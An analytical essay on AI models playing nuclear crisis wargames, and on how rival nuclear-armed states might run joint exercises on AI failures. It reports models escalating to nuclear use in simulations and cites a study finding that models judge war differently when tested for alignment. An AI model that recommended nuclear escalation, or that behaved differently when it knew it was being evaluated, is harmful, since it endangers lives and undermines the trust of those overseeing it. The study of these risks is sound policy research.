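Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar escalation but did not see it at first. Their 2026 paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, played by AI models that the paper does not name. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and that version ended in nuclear use.

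They suspect that a game's objectives drive escalation more than any disposition of the model does. But they ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, as he gave the models a menu of moves and more definite goals. Free-form moves also require a person or a model to decide what each move achieves, which may be a third difference.

Panda and Reddie offer another explanation. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats, resolve and deterrence much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

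This account and League and Dawson's could both be right, since an aggressive goal could bring out habits learned in training. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's design substantially reduced escalation, which supports the view that instructions matter. Even the language of the prompt could make a difference. In August 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* tested nine models on one fixed nuclear decision, varying only the prompt's language.

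Rigid rules don't guarantee restraint or aggression, but they limit the behavior a player can show. A simple security-dilemma game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) produced frequent early wars, even though it offered no nuclear strategy to imitate. A wargame's format may also affect whether it escalates. The Stanford brief cites a 2021 finding, from well before language models made the decisions in wargames, that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

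League and Dawson propose a sensible way to separate the causes. They would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the model writes its own moves or picks from a menu, and whether it sets its own goals or receives them. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic: four combinations at 80 runs each make 320. The result would still describe only that model. Running it a thousand times would measure its bias more precisely, but wouldn't show how far the model departs from human judgement.

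### From a simulated crisis to a real one

In the crises that worry most governments, AI advises the people who make the decisions. Applying Payne's results to such a crisis requires assuming that the model would give the same advice outside the game and that leaders would follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recommends a nuclear strike in 40 of 100 crises and leaders accept that advice one time in 20. The advice would then lead to two strikes, but the same system might prevent more than two by advising restraint in the other 60 crises or by catching a false alarm. A simulation without people can estimate how often the model recommends a strike, but not how often leaders would accept that advice.

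*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in a wargame predicts its advice in an operations room. If a model's judgement shifts when it is tested, it may also behave differently in an obvious game. The effect of its advice also depends on the user. The BOUNDAR(ies) players discounted machine advice, but a tired duty officer might not.

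Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe enough for that use. The paper lists five ways such games can fail:

- **Decision laundering:** a choice gains authority because it appears to come from neutral analysis.
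- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can see why the model acting as umpire ruled as it did.
- **Role collapse:** a model stops behaving like the leader or state it is supposed to represent.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** the umpire's rulings make the conflict worse, whatever the players intended.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the models miss options that an inventive opponent would find.

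Two of the five concern the umpire, who is missing from most of the public argument. If a model acting as umpire rules that a warning shot sank a ship, it can start a war that neither player chose. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) raises a related concern from traditional wargaming, where the umpire can become the dominant player and a game can look valid while misleading everyone. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. This seems right for Payne's study, which is more valuable as a warning about three possible AI advisers than as a forecast of war.

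Others object to any use of models as substitutes for human players. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, points out that people forget things, hold grudges and know far less than a language model does, and that these weaknesses are part of what wargames are used to study. Her doubt that models will ever play such games as experts do is harder to defend, given how quickly models change. But a more capable model would not necessarily behave more like a person, and perfect recall of a treaty could make it a worse substitute for a minister.

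Defenders of the simulations mostly make more modest claims. According to *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining. Panda and Reddie reject model-only games as evidence about human conflict, but would still use models to write scenarios, suggest an adversary's replies and analyse game records afterwards. League and Dawson go further, arguing that if people and AI will make future decisions together, a game without AI leaves out part of the decision-making.

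Exploring scenarios doesn't require estimating how likely they are, so most of the objections about sample size and realism matter much less there. But the models have to produce something new. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An organiser who uses models to generate crises will need to discard the ones that only repeat history, and could then give the rest to human teams, some with an AI adviser and some without.

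## Holding an exercise between rival nuclear-armed states

Proud Prophet had no Soviet players to correct American beliefs about Moscow. Bringing Russian or Chinese players into a game on AI would require the consent of their governments, which guard their nuclear procedures closely. There appears to be no public record of rival governments jointly holding an official game about a crisis involving both AI and nuclear weapons. The nearest precedents are the unofficial scenario workshops that SIPRI helped run in New York and Stockholm.

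### What the proposals ask for

Most published proposals are for something less than a game between adversaries. They are also easy to misread, because they use "exercise" for both tabletop discussions and manoeuvres with real forces.

In the SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) wants states to map how a crisis could escalate across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Wan proposes that like-minded states first hold detailed talks on thresholds and proportionate responses. Their wargames and joint military exercises would strengthen the deterrence signals they send to adversaries. Once relations improve, their conclusions could become a basis for negotiating with other states, including rivals, which would not have taken part in the exercises.

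In an earlier SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, national declarations on the use of AI in nuclear forces, and talks in which nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They do not recommend joint exercises.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has come closest to calling for rivals to take part in the same exercise. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that states use tabletop exercises on concrete scenarios in their further talks about such measures. Talks at the UN would probably bring some rivals together, but the recommendation covers AI in international security generally and does not mention nuclear crises. An earlier text with the same main title, by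 Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), came out of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It lists tabletop exercises among the measures that AI companies or governments could adopt.

Governments have mostly proposed notifying each other of military exercises and letting foreign observers watch them. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a UNIDIR catalogue of official proposals made between 2015 and 2024, includes both ideas. Under both, each country still runs its own exercise, and the other side learns when it will happen or what it looks like.

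The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based think tank, has published or joined several related efforts, though none is a game between adversaries. In the ELN's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin calls for regular hotline tests and for advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. The ELN's *Firebreaks* project, run with two American partners, uses tabletop exercises to judge policies for limiting AI risks in the US nuclear forces, then consults experts on other nuclear-armed states. At a workshop described in the *ELN workshop report* (2024), members and outside experts explored AI prototypes that might help reduce nuclear risk.

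Puscas also provides some evidence of what governments might accept. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, delegates from a range of countries scored possible CBMs from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and then for expected impact.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Track 2 exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
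| Agreed principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| A new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates much preferred discussing scenarios to setting up institutions. However, the impact scores are predictions, and the report does not name the countries, so the nuclear-armed states may be less keen than the others. The survey also did not ask about playing a scenario together, which demands more of officials than discussing one.

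### What rivals could learn

Rivals can disagree about whether an attack was aimed at nuclear forces. Wan gives the example of Operation Spider Web, in which Ukraine used 117 AI-trained drones against airfields across Russia in June 2025. The apparent targets were bombers that had launched cruise missiles at Ukraine, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the aircraft put out of action could also carry nuclear weapons. Moscow had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped.

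An organiser could give an American team and a Russian team the same report of such an attack between fictional states. Each team would write down what it thought the attacker intended before hearing the other's answer. Wan points out that ministries within one government may also disagree about how escalatory an action is, so each team should include people from more than one ministry.

A joint exercise could also expose disagreements that the US–Chinese statement of November 2024 on human control leaves hidden. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Su and colleagues quote, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. If software deleted radar tracks it classified as noise before any officer saw them, a human would still decide whether to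 launch, so the system would be consistent with the wording of the joint statement. But the software would affect what the president knows, so it would arguably break the American promise.

According to Su and colleagues, China uses "NC3" mainly for software for technical command systems, while the United States also uses it for the infrastructure for planning, situational awareness and managing forces. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has objected to any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement". Teams that had to decide whether to leave the radar filter switched on would probably discover these differences sooner than diplomats comparing definitions. Gryazin suggests a minimum standard the teams could apply: leaders must know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them.

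The most practical use of a joint exercise may be to test a hotline message about an AI failure. Such a message is hard to write because a deliberate attacker would send the same one. In the first run, for example, a software failure sends Blue's uncrewed submarine toward one of Red's missile submarines. The Blue players know about the failure and have 20 minutes to explain it. The Red players see only the approach, and record what they think is happening before and after the message arrives. In a second run, the approach is deliberate and Blue's message falsely blames the software.

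If Red believes both messages, or neither, the wording needs to include something Red can check, such as the vehicle's position and a promised turn away. Even a few runs could reveal a bad message before anyone has to send it.

### Whether exercises change what states do

There is little direct evidence that joint exercises between rivals work. Proud Prophet involved only one government, and its effect on policy is uncertain. There is no official AI exercise between rivals to study, so the case for holding one rests on older confidence-building measures.

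Some communication channels and agreements between rivals have lasted well. Puscas notes that Moscow and Washington used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Opatowski reports that the US nuclear risk reduction centre, which exchanges messages with its Russian counterpart, handled about 24,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty. These notifications show that rivals will use a channel routinely, but not that it prevented a war. Rivals have also extended old agreements to new technology. In 2021, Norway and Russia updated their agreement on avoiding incidents at sea to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles.

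Other measures have fared badly. Wan describes how two of them collapsed or declined as relations between Russia and the West worsened: the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information, and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. CBMs may therefore fail when states need them most. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare relevant activities each year, but many file irregularly or not at all. Puscas adds that a declaration can reduce trust if it conflicts with public information, even when the cause is a clerical mistake.

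Selection effects make the evidence even harder to interpret. Governments that agree to a joint exercise are probably already more worried about accidents, or on better terms, than those that refuse. If they later avoid a crisis, the exercise may have had nothing to do with it. Evaluators would learn more by checking whether both governments adopted the message format they had tested, changed a procedure, or, during the next incident, called the contact they had met at the exercise.

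### Objections and replies

Governments have good reasons to keep their best-informed people away from such a game. In their workshop proceedings, Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security arrangements that require them to reveal much about their capabilities. Using fictional countries and invented systems helps players avoid such disclosures. Shoker and colleagues also note that AI companies often share safety research while withholding work that improves performance. Players could likewise discuss how to report a failure without revealing how well the system normally works.

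Players' reactions can reveal sensitive information. An officer who holds fire after an alarm reveals something about their government's real threshold for firing, and an officer who knows this may act tougher than the government would. The P5 have said jointly that ambiguity is inherent in some deterrence strategies, so they are unlikely to be candid about when they would use nuclear weapons. Players are more likely to respond honestly if a joint exercise covers the first hour after a malfunction and stops well before a nuclear decision.

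Playing only with allies avoids much of this problem, but may not reassure the rival. Wan argues that clearer deterrence signals leave less room for miscalculation. That holds only if the adversary understands the signals as intended, and in Proud Prophet even two groups of Americans failed to understand each other's signals. An adversary could also see an allied game as a rehearsal. Advance notice would help. In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of major strategic exercises at least 14 days ahead. Allies could give the same notice of a large AI wargame and publish what they learned about accidents. Without some such step, an allied game prepares for a conflict and does little to build confidence with the other side.

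China's doubts about risk reduction are a more serious obstacle. Wan thinks competition with the United States stands in the way of arrangements like the old US–Soviet ones. In its official papers, China calls for a mutual no-first-use agreement among the nuclear-weapon states and wants those with the largest arsenals to lead on reductions. A country with a smaller arsenal might also suspect that making crises safer would embolden its stronger rival.

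China has called for a comprehensive assessment of emerging technologies and for rules on their military use. An organiser could build on that interest by including a round in which both sides have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese players could then discuss a policy their government cares about, and everyone could see whether the other team still believed the pledge after its AI reported a launch.

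Egypt, Iran and South Africa are among the states without nuclear weapons that have expressed concern about risk reduction distracting from disarmament or replacing it. In closed meetings, officials from non-nuclear states have also said that an emphasis on human control could legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, such objections led the United States to drop the principle of human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. Non-nuclear states could object on the same grounds to a game in which players choose from a list of nuclear strikes.

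In his European Leadership Network commentary, Gryazin replies that risk reduction lowers the danger now, while wider disarmament negotiations are blocked. This is a fair answer to the claim that risk reduction and disarmament are alternatives, but it does not address a government that attends a game every year and changes nothing. Organisers could make such inaction more awkward by inviting non-nuclear states to play the neighbours who would suffer the fallout, and by setting a date for participants to report what they had changed.

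### Organising the exercise

The organiser has to choose between Track 1, which involves officials, Track 2, which involves outside experts, and Track 1.5, which mixes them. Officials have to defend their government's position, so outside experts can speak more freely, but they can't commit a government or change its procedures as officials can. A Track 1.5 exercise with officials attending in a personal capacity looks like the best start. If the scenario is an AI failure, the people who staff warning centres and hotlines would be more useful participants than ambassadors.

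The organiser also needs to keep the subject narrow. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. A game about one part of nuclear command, such as the warning message that reaches a leader, can at least represent that part accurately.

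A host must be acceptable to every side. UNIDIR's being part of the UN helps, but the nine governments that funded its AI work in 2024 were all US allies except Switzerland, and Microsoft also contributed. A Russian or Chinese delegation might object to those funders. Two institutes, one from each side, could instead host the exercise together and share the cost.

The two sides should also write the scenario together. Fictional countries are safer for rivals than real ones, but if one side invents them alone, the other will look for an insulting portrayal of itself. Arguing over the briefing would also be useful, since the teams would have to agree on what each country knows about the other's AI. Halfway through the exercise, the teams could swap countries and explain the other side's alarm, which they had dismissed earlier.

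The Chatham House rule is a sensible minimum for attribution, but officials will report to their governments regardless. The organiser should allow this openly and forbid naming speakers or their countries in public. Both teams could also approve a written log of the moves, so that neither can later circulate its own version of what happened.

A joint communiqué is probably too ambitious. Participants in the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative (CEND), which brings together states with and without nuclear weapons, including some outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, did not approve its outcome documents by consensus. The teams could more realistically produce a draft format for messages about AI incidents, a list of AI uses that both found alarming, or a shared glossary. In 2013, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed to exchange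 lists of their national cyber terms, with a consensus glossary as a long-term goal. Where the teams can't agree, the hosts can publish a summary in their own name.

### Where it could happen

On 16 July 2026, an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for longer decision times, better crisis communications and fail-safe reviews, in which states check their safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use. The declaration doesn't bind any government, and "reckless" is vague, but players in an exercise could discuss how the term applies to particular systems.

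The P5 process is the most natural official forum for a first exercise. Gryazin wants its members to develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. A scenario about a false AI warning would cover all three. The main drawback is that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not members.

India and Pakistan would therefore need a separate exercise, which could draw on their conflict in May 2025. During that conflict, mainstream broadcasters in both countries showed AI-generated material about strikes and territorial gains that never happened. A scenario about a fake video of a strike would be familiar to both teams and would not require them to reveal nuclear secrets. The players could also test an AI hotline, which Su and colleagues think could be particularly relevant to these two countries.

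Other forums suit parts of the problem. The OSCE includes Russia and the United States but not China, and Gryazin suggests it examine conventional exercises and incidents involving AI. Su and colleagues see CEND and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain as places to try out ideas with a wider group of states. They think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic, and expect more from risk-reduction talks between two governments or in existing groups.

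The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review meetings are better suited to promoting an exercise than to running one. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) was an online briefing held on 10 February, before that year's review conference, and did not include a game. States failed to agree on a final document at the previous conference, in 2022, but Opatowski notes that the passages on risk reduction were not the reason.

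The United States and China could start without any of these forums. They could ask a small group of experts from both countries to apply the 2024 statement on human control to one hypothetical warning system, and see whether the experts reach the same answer.
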